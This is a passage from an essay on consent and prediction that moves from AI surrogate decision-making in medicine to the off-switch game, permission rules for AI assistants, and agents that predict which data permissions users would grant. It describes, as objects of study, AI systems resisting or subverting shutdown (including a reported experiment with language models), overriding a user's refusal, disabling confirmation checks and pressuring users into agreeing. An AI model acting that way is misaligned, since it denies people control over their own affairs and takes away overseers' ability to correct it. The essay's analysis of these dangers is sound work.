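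An accurate predictor could make that position hard to keep. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* suggests that surrogates and doctors might become morally or legally obliged to follow it. One way to avoid imposing either arrangement is to let people choose while they are well. Someone who writes "if I cannot decide, do what the program predicts" has exercised her authority in advance, so her doctors can rely on that decision even though the prediction has no authority by itself.

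### Consent a person would have given

Defenders of predictors could say that although S has not consented, she *would* consent, or refuse, if anyone could ask her. Philosophers call this *hypothetical consent*, and many doubt that it has any moral force. The best-known criticism is the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's reply to John Rawls, who had defended principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them under fair conditions. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all, even a weak one.

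Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, applies the remark to consent. Consenting is exercising a power, and a power has no effect unless someone exercises it. Hypothetical consent therefore has no effect, just as water that would have been there if things had been different does not help a thirsty person.

Enoch also considers the suspicion that hypothetical consent is an unnecessary step in justifying treatment. Suppose a patient arrives unconscious and needs a blood transfusion to survive. She would presumably consent because she wants to go on living and cares about people and projects. If the transfusion is permissible because she would consent, and she would consent for those reasons, then it is permissible because of those reasons, and her hypothetical consent seems to add nothing.

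Enoch accepts everything except the last step, which he rejects by analogy with explanations in science. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If a biological process works with any soluble substance, the substance's solubility explains what happens better than its detailed structure does. Likewise, the patient might agree because she fears death, obeys doctors or wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat her whenever she would agree, whatever her reason, then what matters is that she would agree. This answers one argument that hypothetical consent can't count for anything, but it doesn't prove that it does.

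To show that it does count, Enoch replaces the patient with a Christian Scientist whose religion forbids transfusions. She is also unconscious, and surviving would be just as good for her. Neither patient has consented, yet the two cases seem different, and the natural explanation is that only the first would have consented if asked. Enoch isn't sure whether this makes it wrong to treat the Christian Scientist, but is confident that it matters.

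Enoch's explanation uses the two values discussed earlier, non-alienation (living by one's own deep commitments) and sovereignty (having the last word). Hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation. If doctors learn that the patient's faith forbids transfusions, they can avoid making her survival depend on something she rejects. But hypothetical consent can't serve sovereignty, because she has had no say in the decision.

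This also settles much of the dispute between Annoni and the P4's designers. Both sides are right about the value they have in mind. A good predictor could help S's life end or continue in keeping with what she cared about, which is one thing people mean by respecting autonomy, but it could not make the outcome her decision.

### The patient down the corridor

Suppose Nora arrives unconscious and will die within minutes without a transfusion. Ruth also needs a transfusion, but she is awake and clear-headed. For each woman, a predictor gives a 99% probability that she would agree if asked. The doctor should start Nora's transfusion immediately but ask Ruth before starting hers.

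The remaining 1% is one reason to ask, since asking takes a minute and would identify the rare patient who refuses, but it can't be the main reason. Even if the predictor never made a mistake, Ruth could still object to the doctor putting a needle in her arm without asking, and proof that she would have said yes would not answer her objection.

Elections work in the same way. Even if a polling company had called every result correctly for fifty years, its forecast would not put anyone in office. If the government cancelled the vote because the result was certain, the predicted winner would not have won. The forecast was about how voters would use their power to choose, and they never used it. The prediction about Ruth is also about how she would use a power she still has. If the doctor acts on it without asking her, the prediction is useless as evidence of any real choice, because the doctor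 has prevented the choice.

Nora has the same rights over her body, but for the next few minutes she cannot consent. Somebody else has to decide what happens to her, even if the decision is to let her die, so the doctor takes no decision away from Nora by acting on the prediction. The doctor uses the prediction to guide the choice she makes for Nora, and Nora's own values are a better guide than the doctor's. This makes the transfusion permissible without consent.

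Ruth would lose the chance to ask questions as well as the chance to say yes. She might ask whether iron tablets would work instead. A perfect prediction might show that she would accept the doctor's answer, but she would never have heard it. Letting her object once the doctor had begun would not be enough either, because she would have to notice what was happening and speak up in time, when it was the doctor's job to get her permission first.

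They differ in whether anyone can ask the patient before the decision has to be made, not just in whether she is awake. If Nora's transfusion could safely wait an hour and she would be lucid by then, the doctor should wait. A surgeon who notices a harmless cyst while repairing a hernia should leave it alone and ask the patient later, even if she is sure he would want it out. When an AI agent predicts which software permissions its user would grant, the user can usually answer for himself too.

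Nora's earlier decisions also take priority over any prediction. If she carries a signed card refusing blood, the doctor doesn't need to guess whether she would refuse it. A patient with dementia may be unable to make a whole treatment decision but can still show fear or relief, and Earp and colleagues think doctors should find out about such present attitudes wherever possible.

In their 2026 article, Earp and colleagues say that the P4 should look for the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if fear or weakness of will would have led her to choose something else. This further separates prediction from consent. A patient with a morbid fear of needles might have refused an intravenous drug while she was competent, but Earp and colleagues do not think that doctors should withhold it for that reason once she is incapacitated. If Nora had such a fear, the predictor could recommend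 the transfusion even though she would have said no. Giving it may well be the kindest way to treat her while she is unconscious. If Ruth has the same fear and refuses, her doctor can offer a numbing cream and explain the risks again, but can't use Ruth's deeper values as a reason to put the needle in.

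## An AI that knows what a person wants

Ruth's doctor had to ask her about the transfusion even though a predictor had given her answer with near certainty. Designers of AI systems face the same problem whenever they let a machine act on its predictions of what someone wants. In a model developed by researchers at Berkeley, such a machine has a reason to check with the person first only while it might be wrong about what the person wants.

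### How machines learn preferences

Chatbots learn preferences mostly from comparisons. A chatbot writes two answers to one question, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that the reward model gives its answers high scores. Other systems learn from behaviour, as when a video site infers a viewer's tastes from what she watches. Both methods usually assume that people choose what they value more, apart from random mistakes, and so treat every choice as evidence of what people value.

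*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the outlook behind these methods "preferentist". On this view, a machine that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the idea into three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain at first what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) takes these principles as its starting point.

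A machine built this way has no goals of its own that could conflict with its user's, and nobody has to write down everything people care about. But the principles do not mention permission. Under them, a user's "yes, go ahead" is only more behaviour from which the machine can infer a preference.

### The off-switch game

Suppose Omar's software assistant can spend money from his account, and it finds the last ticket for a concert. If he wants to go, buying it would make him better off by 10. If he doesn't, the wasted money would make him worse off by 20. The assistant is 90% sure that he wants to go.

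*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses choices of this kind. The machine in the paper aims to do what is best for a human and has three options.

1. It can act at once, without giving the human a chance to stop it.
2. It can switch itself off, which counts as 0.
3. It can announce what it proposes to do and wait. The human then either lets the act go ahead or switches the machine off.

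Call the act's value to the human U. The machine does not know U, but it can work out the average it should expect, E[U]. The best it can do without waiting is the larger of E[U] and 0, or max(E[U], 0). Now suppose it waits, and the human allows the act exactly when U is positive. The result is then U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which averages out at E[max(U, 0)]. The value of waiting is the difference:

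E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

If a person will allow an act only when it is good for them, a machine that is unsure whether it is good can expect to do at least as well by letting them decide as by deciding itself. The person can allow the act if it is good and stop it if it is bad, while the machine would have to make one choice for both cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that letting the person decide is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the act could be either good or bad for them.

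For Omar's ticket, buying at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because Omar would stop the purchase if he didn't want to go. The gain of 2 is the expected loss he would prevent, and it shrinks as the assistant becomes more certain that he wants to go.

| Chance that Omar wants the ticket | Buy at once | Wait | Gain from waiting | Gain if asking costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
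| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | −0.5 |

Asking interrupts Omar, so the last column includes a penalty of 0.5 for it. With that penalty, the assistant should ask him only if there is more than a 2.5% chance that he doesn't want the ticket, which is true only in the first case.

The game was designed to study safety. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. If the machine is unsure what people want, it has a reason to let them switch it off, because someone who does so probably has information the machine lacks.

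This reasoning assumes that the human chooses rationally, which in the game means allowing acts that are good for them and stopping acts that are bad for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. Adults also make mistakes. If Omar gives the wrong answer a tenth of the time, waiting is worth 7.9 in the first case, which is still more than 7. But if the assistant is certain that he wants the ticket, waiting is worth only 9 and buying at once is worth 10, so it does better not to ask, even when asking carries no penalty.

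Later work confirms the importance of the machine's uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the machine's best choice for any pattern of beliefs and human errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with an imperfectly rational human, a machine will leave its off switch working only if it takes account of its own uncertainty. But designers can't simply make a machine doubt everything, because it then couldn't identify anything worth proposing.

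### Asking for information and asking for permission

In this game, Omar's answer matters only as information about U, so the assistant would have no reason to ask him if it could get the same information elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the human is not the only source of information, the machine may have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide. An assistant that could read Omar's diary might do this. They also point out that a machine that knew exactly what someone valued could still lack an important fact, such as that Omar will be at a funeral that night. But that gives the machine a reason to ask only until it learns the fact.

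The game also can't represent a person who sensibly refuses something good for him. The man beside the playground would rather the children fetched their own balls, but he says no when they ask. In the game, his refusal is a mistake. The human can only press the switch or not press it, so someone who missed the announcement would seem to have agreed. People have a chance to object, but nobody has to get their consent.

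Suppose Omar's assistant must also follow a rule that it may spend his money only if he has told it that it may. However sure it is that he wants the ticket, it can no longer buy it at once. It can leave the ticket unbought, which is worth 0, or it can ask. If it is certain that he wants the ticket and will say so, asking is worth 10 − 0.5, or 9.5, so it asks. It had no reason to ask in the original game. Now it does, because Omar's answer changes what it may do, even though it learns nothing new about his tastes.

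People seem to treat consenting and wanting as separate matters when they decide what to let an AI do. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed each of them three AI advisors discussing eight everyday dilemmas. One advisor matched both the decision that the person's values favoured and the reasons for it, another matched only the decision, and the third only the reasons. When participants then considered using the advisors for new tasks, they chose none of the three 12% of the time if the task was to consult one, and 38% of the time if it was to let one act on their behalf, although one of the three always shared their values.

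Some participants may have doubted the advisors' competence, since an advisor can share a person's values and still write a clumsy email. The tasks were also hypothetical, and most choices went to one of the advisors. But the 38% is hard to explain if people think an AI that shares their values needs nothing more from them before it acts.

### Whether a good enough learner would learn to ask

Alignment researchers have informally discussed a household robot that acts on its owner's permission instead of trying to maximise what she wants. It does nothing until it is confident that she wants a particular act and understands its consequences. Although knowing more about her would make it more useful, it doesn't pry into her private life, because she has not agreed to that.

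People value making their own decisions, but a machine that learned their preferences perfectly would learn this too and leave those decisions to them. If someone didn't care about deciding, there would seem to be no point in making them do it.

No machine learns preferences perfectly, and one that has misjudged what its owner wants may also have misjudged how much she wants to be asked. A separate rule requiring permission still protects her when the learning goes wrong, though this practical reason would weaken as machines improved. The other reason for the rule is that a person's authority does not depend on how much she enjoys using it. A shy person who hates to be consulted still owns her money. If she would prefer not to be asked, she can tell the machine to use its judgement, and then it has her permission.

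The proposal is also flawed, because it defines informed consent as wanting an act and understanding its consequences, which leaves out the person's decision. If Omar understands everything about the concert and badly wants to go, he meets this definition before he says anything, and the robot could buy the ticket. Wanting to go, however strongly, cannot replace deciding to go. But the proposal is right that permission can cover more than its exact words. Someone who always takes cream does not expect to be asked about it when they ask for coffee.

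### Permission as a penalty

Designers could build the rule into Omar's assistant by adding a penalty for spending his money without permission. Suppose the penalty is 15. If the assistant is certain that he wants the first ticket, buying it immediately scores 10 − 15, or −5, while asking still scores 9.5, so in this case the assistant asks.

Now suppose the concert is the last one by a singer Omar has loved since he was fifteen. The evening would be worth 30 to him. But he has promised himself to buy nothing for pleasure until he has repaid his sister, so he would refuse the ticket. The assistant scores 30 − 15, or 15, if it buys the ticket anyway, and 0 if it respects his refusal. So it buys the ticket, even if Omar has already said no.

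Counting how much keeping his promise matters to Omar might lower the value from 30 to 20, but the assistant would still gain 5 by overruling him. Arguing that nothing Omar refuses can ever be worth having repeats the game's assumption that people only refuse what is bad for them.

A penalty of 31 would protect Omar's refusal in this case, but not if the concert were worth 32. Benavoli and colleagues examine this problem for a machine that must obey an instruction to shut down, and show that the value assigned to obeying has to exceed everything the machine could gain by disobeying. These gains can add up over many tasks, while the penalty for disobeying applies only once. For example, if Omar's assistant received a single penalty of 15 for switching off its own confirmation screen, and then made three purchases worth 6 each, it would have a net gain of 3.

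Making the number infinite does not help. If a machine earns an infinite bonus for obeying, every obedient plan is worth infinity, and it can't tell a good plan from a poor one. If it instead faces an infinite penalty for disobeying, any plan with the slightest chance of a breach becomes infinitely bad. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend a *lexicographic* ordering, in which the machine first compares plans by whether they obey the instruction and considers how useful they are only to break ties. Applied to permission, this ordering is a constraint. The assistant first rules out every purchase Omar has not permitted, however good the concert, and then looks for the best of what remains.

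Benavoli and colleagues also explain why a machine would have trouble learning this ordering from preference data. If the data leave out what the person instructed each time, the machine learns only whether people usually like to shut it down. Similarly, an assistant trained on what people enjoyed buying, with no record of whether they had agreed beforehand, would learn only that people like concert tickets. The researchers think it is more sensible to build in the top layer and let the machine learn the rest.

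Some designs score waiting for the human separately from the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), for example, gives a machine +1 for waiting and −1 for acting directly or switching itself off. A waiting score works as a constraint only if designers combine it with the task score so that no success at the task can outweigh it.

Writing the rule into a machine's instructions is not enough either. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and should take precedence over the user's.

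### What a constraint costs

A penalty handles emergencies better than an absolute constraint. Suppose Nora is unconscious and needs blood, and saving her life is worth 1,000. A machine with a penalty of 15 gives her the blood, while a machine that may never act without a grant lets her die. But suppose Ruth also needs blood and has refused it. Saving her life is also worth 1,000, so the machine with the penalty overrules her. It can't treat the two women differently, because its decision depends only on how much good the transfusion would do.

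A constraint can permit Nora's transfusion and forbid Ruth's if it makes an exception for people who can't be asked in time and haven't already refused. This exception doesn't settle every emergency. Suppose the only way to get a dying child to hospital is to take a neighbour's car, and the neighbour is standing beside it saying no. Many people would take the car. So a reasonable constraint on using other people's property must give way when someone else's life is at stake, and its designers have to decide how much must be at stake before it does. They are then weighing refusals against benefits, as they would under the penalty, but only in rare disasters rather than also in everyday cases like the concert tickets.

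Constraints are also hard to apply under uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues imagine a robot whose highest rule is not to kill. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that took the rule literally could not drive out to fetch a coffee. Similarly, a machine that must never act without permission could never act on a yes, because it might always have misheard. So the rule has to depend on what the machine has good reason to believe. Under a rule modelled on Canada's fault test for sexual assault, a machine could act on a yes that it had good reason to think it heard, but not on a guess about what its user would like.

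A less obvious problem is that the rule gives the machine a reason to obtain a yes. In the original game, an uncertain machine does best when the human answers truthfully. But suppose the assistant is sure that Omar would love the concert, but may not buy the ticket unless he agrees. It loses 30 points if he says no, so it would do better by asking when he is tired, mentioning the singer's age or asking five times. Lee's partner got her agreement in a similar way, after an hour of coaxing. The rule must therefore require valid consent, which excludes a yes that the machine obtained by pestering or deceit.

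Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, lists what such a rule would have to cover. The person must express consent visibly and freely, with true beliefs and a sound mind, while paying attention. Whoever receives the consent must not have misled or dominated them. Singh's list combines the mental-state and communicative views. An assistant will find it much harder to tell whether Omar was paying attention than to record what he said.

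Singh is mainly concerned with settings in which many people have software agents acting for them. Suppose Alice's agent is about to post a picture of her with some friends. The agent may know exactly what Alice wants, but it should also make sure that her friends consent, and a better model of Alice would not help with that. An agent can rely less on knowing its own user when its actions affect more people.

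The most familiar drawback of a permission rule is constant asking. If the assistant takes 40 small steps to plan a holiday and each question imposes a burden of 0.5, asking about every step imposes a burden of 20, which may be more than the help is worth. Too many questions can also make the answers less meaningful. Singh observes that people consent to whatever terms a website offers, because the terms are complicated and they cannot negotiate. Someone who clicks "agree" for the fortieth time may not have decided anything. Singh wants a method that is explicit without being tedious. For example, Omar could give the assistant one permission to book trains and hotels up to a certain price, and it would ask him again only about things outside those limits. He would be choosing to give up some control over the details.

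### When a yes becomes evidence of desire

A machine can also make the opposite mistake and treat permission as proof of desire. Suppose Maya works in a shop that uses an app to fill extra Saturday shifts, and the app asks whether she can work this Saturday. She would much rather not, but she freely agrees because her manager would otherwise have to ring round everybody. The app then records that Maya accepts Saturday shifts and offers her more.

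The app can quickly become too confident that Maya likes what she accepts. Suppose it starts with a 50% chance that she likes Saturday work, and assumes that people who like it accept 90% of the time and people who dislike it accept 20% of the time. After she accepts once, the app raises the chance that she likes it to 82%. After two acceptances it reaches 95%, and after three, 99%. But if people who dislike Saturday work accept it 70% of the time, because they hate to let a manager down, three acceptances should raise the chance only to 68%.

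This error makes the earlier one worse. The app's 99% estimate is above the level at which Omar's assistant stopped asking. If the app decides when to ask in the same way, it will start putting Maya down for Saturdays without checking. Each time she said yes, she gave permission for one shift, but the app would use those answers together as a reason to stop asking. If the app had needed her permission for each shift, it would still have misjudged her tastes, but she could have said no to the fourth.

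People's choices can mislead a machine about what they value. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention a smoker who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program could predict each cigarette and still get his values wrong. They built a model that allows for temptation and false beliefs. In one test, someone chose a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once, and the model still assigned a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. When 120 people judged explanations for similar journeys past the doughnut shop, they also rated highest the ones that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

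This approach could help Maya if the app's designers added obligingness to the list of reasons why people choose what they don't want. But the app would need a good deal of information about her situation. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that people's circumstances may constrain what they do, and that those who train models on data about people's behavior may not have information about each individual. For example, the app's record of Maya's yes does not include the manager's phone calls.

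A simpler remedy is for the app to keep two records. One would list the shifts Maya has agreed to, and the app could rely on it only for those shifts. The other would list what she likes, which the app would learn by asking a different question, such as whether she would like more Saturdays. She might say yes to that out of politeness too, so it would help if her manager couldn't see the reply. Refusals should likewise be kept separate from dislikes. Omar turned down the singer's last concert to save money, and an assistant that concluded he disliked the singer might not tell him about a free concert.

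People who agree to share their data face a similar problem over a longer period. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes an "autonomy trap", in which a person consents to a system's use of her data and the system's predictions later narrow her options in a quite different part of her life. If a company treats her consent as permission to infer whatever it likes, she gives away more than she meant to.

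### Aiming at something other than preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think designers should stop treating an individual's preferences as the target. They argue that even current methods don't target those preferences in practice. The people who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge how helpful or harmless each answer is, rather than report what they would personally like. The researchers think a general-purpose AI should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, and that society should work out together what that ideal requires.

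A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows for certain what someone values, or that her preferences in one setting hold in another. When she has to choose between options that are hard to compare, it helps her understand them and leaves the decision to her. It also respects other people, and may refuse to help her harm them.

This leaves more room for consent than preferentism does, but the two norms that protect the user's decisions both cover cases where the assistant doesn't know what she values or which option is best. Ruth's and Omar's cases show that a norm is also needed when the assistant *does* know. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests. This is good advice if it means that the assistant should remind her of her values before carrying out a request. But her values do not entitle the assistant to do what she has refused,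 just as Ruth's did not entitle her doctor to.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come closest to a norm of permission when they discuss groups. If most users told developers they would enjoy an AI that can generate copyrighted stories, adding up preferences would favour building it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the copyright holders a veto over the majority's preference. The holders could refuse because the work is theirs, just as the ladder's owner could refuse her neighbour, without having to show that they would lose more than the readers would gain. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permissions for AI agents, likewise separates permissions from the aim of making an agent follow its user's goals, and observes that the two can conflict.

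### Machines that change what people want

The off-switch game takes Omar's desires as given, but a machine that talks to him every day can change them. It could satisfy his preferences by finding him concerts he likes, or by gradually getting him to like whatever concerts are easy to find. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the usual training methods record preferences once, when developers collect the data, so the finished system keeps relying on those preferences while its users change.

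Updating the snapshot would not solve the problem if the system itself caused the change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gives the example of a recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment. It shows people more and more short, fast videos, which over time may shorten their attention spans and leave them with less patience for anything longer. A test that checks only whether people get what they say they want can't distinguish this system from one that respects them.

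Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how a system may change people while trying to benefit them. One of their five requirements caps how far and how fast the system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how those preferences would have developed under some baseline. Another is that the person, looking back at the end, should not be too dissatisfied with what happened. The other three concern false beliefs, conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper commitments, and keeping options open when the system is unsure. The limits on influence and later regret are constraints rather than rewards, so a system can't make up for manipulating someone by entertaining them very well.

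Looking back is a weak test by itself, as Holt's case showed, because a system that changes people can also change how they judge the result. The cap on influence reduces this danger, but it requires designers to choose a baseline, and Kanwal and Tran accept that no baseline suits every case. They also discuss a stricter criterion from Carroll and colleagues, which permits only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person might come to have. They object that it would often require the system to do nothing.

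Requiring consent is an alternative both to doing nothing and to deciding for people how much they may change. Suppose two smokers use the same app, and over six months it makes both of them lose their taste for cigarettes. One signed up for this, while the other downloaded the app to count his steps. The app changed their preferences by the same amount and at the same speed, and both are glad at the end. Any cap on influence that lets the app help the first smoker also lets it change the second smoker's preferences, unless the designers also require his consent.

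Asking him would not be a perfect safeguard. Kanwal and Tran explain that how someone asks a question can help form the preference it is meant to reveal. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. A smoker might agree to the programme because of how the app described it. But he would at least know that the app was going to work on his cravings, and he could tell it to stop.

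## AI agents that predict which permissions a user would grant

Many of the steps an AI agent takes to complete a task use something that belongs to the user. To book a flight, it may have to read his calendar, look up his passport number, send his details to an airline and pay with his card. Asking him before each step would save him little work. But if the agent asks only once, at the start, he can't know what he is agreeing to, because it works out what it needs as it goes. Researchers have therefore begun to build programs that learn which requests a user tends to grant and then answer for him.

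### What people do when an agent asks too often

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has published figures on how people answer permission requests. Its coding agent, Claude Code, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it originally asked before every command and every file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default safe but notes that it kept people from starting a large task and walking away.

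Claude Code users approve almost every permission request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the approval rate at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. Most of the commands are harmless, so a careful reader would approve most of them too. But when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole piece of work, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of these users may just want a different plan, but they have at least read the one they rejected.

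An experiment gives better evidence that people stop reading permission requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may take more care with their own files, but that doesn't easily explain why refusals became less common after more requests.

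The other 910 testers approved the dangerous command, and nothing stopped them from reading it first, but they may not all have consented to it. In Demaree-Cotton and Sommers's experiments, most people accepted a careless yes as consent if the person was able to decide properly. Some testers, however, may have pressed the key out of habit without deciding anything, more like the immigrant who held out her arm in the vaccination queue. A click doesn't show whether the tester chose carelessly or did not choose at all, so a company that knows how few people read its requests can't treat each click as good evidence that the user agreed.

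### A program that answers for the user

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues tried to predict how people would answer requests to share their personal data. They recruited 205 Americans online and asked them to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant. Each participant read 20 short scenarios in which the assistant asked to share information with another program, such as a Social Security number with a tax service. Participants could answer "yes, always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "no, never share". In five scenarios, the request also included information that the task did not require.

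The answers depended heavily on the subject. Participants chose "always share" 56% of the time for entertainment but only 22% for finance. They were wary of giving out passport details or a child's name, even when the task needed them. Older people gave fewer standing permissions and people who knew AI well gave more, while men and women hardly differed. The assistant's mistakes seemed to matter too. When the information was necessary, 17% of participants never chose "always share", compared with 26% when some of it was not, though they also had fewer chances to choose it in the scenarios with mistakes.

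Participants often shared more than they needed to. When they wrongly believed that a task required a piece of information, they shared it with the assistant 78% of the time. They also shared 38% of the information they had correctly recognised as unnecessary. Perhaps they didn't mind who had it, or found it easier to say yes than to think about it.

The researchers combined two methods to predict these answers. In the first, they gave a language model each participant's age range, education, use of AI and attitude to privacy, along with some of their earlier decisions. The model predicted whether the person would allow a new request and gave a confidence level. The second method was *collaborative filtering*, which online shops use to recommend products. It predicts a user's answer to a new request from the answers of people who made similar decisions in the past. When collaborative filtering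 produced a confident prediction, the researchers included it in the language model's input.

In tests on 7,563 decisions by 181 participants, always using questions held back from training, the combined predictor was right 85.1% of the time. When it answered only if it was confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it handled only 25.9% of the requests.

For the user, a wrong grant is usually worse than a wrong refusal, because the agent can ask again after a refusal but can't take back what it has sent. Of the 7,563 decisions, 2,319 were refusals, or about 307 in every 1,000. The predictor wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused, or about 47 in every 1,000 requests overall. The same arithmetic gives the other outcomes per 1,000 requests, rounded to whole numbers.

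| | Predictor grants | Predictor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **User would grant** | 591 | 103 |
| **User would refuse** | 47 | 260 |

About one in fourteen of the predictor's grants would give away something the user wanted to keep. If the predictor acted only when confident, it would decide about 259 of the 1,000 requests and get about 15 wrong, including some that it wrongly refused. The user would still have to answer the other 741.

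Some users would face more of these errors than others. The predictor made no wrong grants for 37% of users. But it was right only 49% of the time for one participant, who was generally happy to share data about travel, health and the home but not about money, shopping or social life. It seems to have applied what it learned in one part of this person's life to another part where they felt differently.

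Accuracy can also be misleading when people usually say yes. A program that granted every request in this test would be right 69% of the time, but it would also grant everything people wanted to refuse. Wu and colleagues' predictor was right slightly less often (66.9%) when it had no data on a person's past decisions. In Claude Code, a program that approved every command would match its users 97% of the time. It would also have matched most of Anthropic's testers on the dangerous command. If people have stopped reading the requests they approve, a program that imitates them perfectly will approve those requests too.

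### People who want to be asked again

On average, participants in Wu and colleagues' survey chose "always share" 34% of the time and "never share" 11% of the time. More than half of their answers therefore included the words "ask me next time". The researchers trained and tested the predictor only on the "always" and "never" answers, which they treated as correct labels.

Counting only standing answers was sensible, because they make it clearer how to treat later requests, but it limits what the results show. Someone who answers "yes, but ask me next time" grants one request and keeps the next decision for herself. A program might correctly predict that she will say yes again, but acting on that prediction would override her instruction to ask. The estimate of 47 wrong grants leaves out such cases, since it covers only requests for which people were willing to give a standing answer.

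People in an 18-minute survey probably don't know how tiresome it is to answer an agent all day. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about certain commands. But these users made that change themselves. A person who gets tired of answering can say so, and until she does, the agent has her earlier instruction to go by.

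### When a prediction can count as a grant

Suppose the woman with the ladder is going abroad for a month. She gives her neighbour the key to the garage and says, "If anyone wants to borrow something, lend them whatever you think I would." A man she has never met asks for the ladder. The neighbour considers what she is like, decides that she would say yes and hands it over. The man now has permission to use it, but only because the owner authorised her neighbour to act on his prediction of what she would do.

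A user can delegate to a program in the same way. She might let it decide which of her details to pass on when it books restaurants and films, but tell it to ask her first about anything involving her bank or her passport. If she understands the arrangement and can end it, there is no good reason to deny that she has consented. She doesn't know every request in advance, but neither did the woman with the ladder. Forcing her to approve each one would also disregard her right to decide how to spend her time.

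The user has to understand that the program guesses which permissions she would grant, roughly how often it guesses wrong, and what kinds of information it will handle. She would not learn any of this from a button marked "personalise my experience". Limits matter because she may trust the program with her taste in music but not with her medical records. Being able to revoke the arrangement matters because she may discover that the program allows more uses of her data than she would.

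Revoking it helps only if she can see what the program has been doing. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop at which thirty experts discussed the risks of AI agents. The paper warns against treating a human who is only nominally "in the loop" as oversight. The person needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand what is going on, and the authority to act. An agent may work faster than anyone can review, and a supervisor may see only the final result. Even with a perfect record of what the agent did, a user can't undo the disclosure of her passport number to an airline. When revoking would come too late, she has to rely more on the limits she set beforehand.

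Users of such a program should also know whether its mistaken grants count as permission. Suppose the neighbour lends out the owner's grandmother's sewing machine, honestly thinking the owner wouldn't mind, and the owner is horrified. If she meant "you decide", the borrower had permission and she accepted the risk of a bad decision. If she meant "lend only what I really would lend", the borrower had no permission, though perhaps neither he nor the neighbour is to blame. The 47 wrong grants are likewise either mistakes the user agreed to accept or uses of her data that she never permitted. A company that offers to decide for people should tell them beforehand which arrangement they are accepting, rather than choose whichever suits it after something goes wrong.

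Suppose the owner went abroad without saying anything. The neighbour has a key for emergencies and knows her well, and he correctly predicts that she would lend him the ladder. He knows as much as he did before, but she hasn't authorised him to act on it. Like Ruth's doctor, an agent that can reach its user doesn't get permission just by correctly predicting what the user would say.

If the user hasn't delegated these decisions to the agent, she may never learn that anyone wanted her data, and so have no chance to give her passport number to the airline but not the hotel. If the company's records later list the disclosure as "approved", they will be wrong, because nobody made that decision.

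Collaborative filtering predicts a person's choices from those of similar people. If nine of the ten people on a street who resemble a ladder's owner lend out their ladders, that is some evidence that she would lend hers. But her neighbours' willingness to lend their own ladders can't release anyone from a duty to her not to take hers without permission.

### Working out what the user has already said

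A user doesn't have to spell out every step for an agent to have permission to take it. A person who tells an agent to book a flight has permitted it to give the airline his name. The agent can work this out from what he said, so it doesn't have to predict what he would say if asked. It is interpreting a permission rather than predicting one, though the two can look alike in practice.

Claude Code now relies mostly on interpreting what the user has authorised. In its auto mode, another AI model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, reviews most of the agent's actions before they happen, such as running commands or sending something to an outside service. It blocks those that look risky unless the user has authorised them. It doesn't normally review reading files or editing the project the user is working on.

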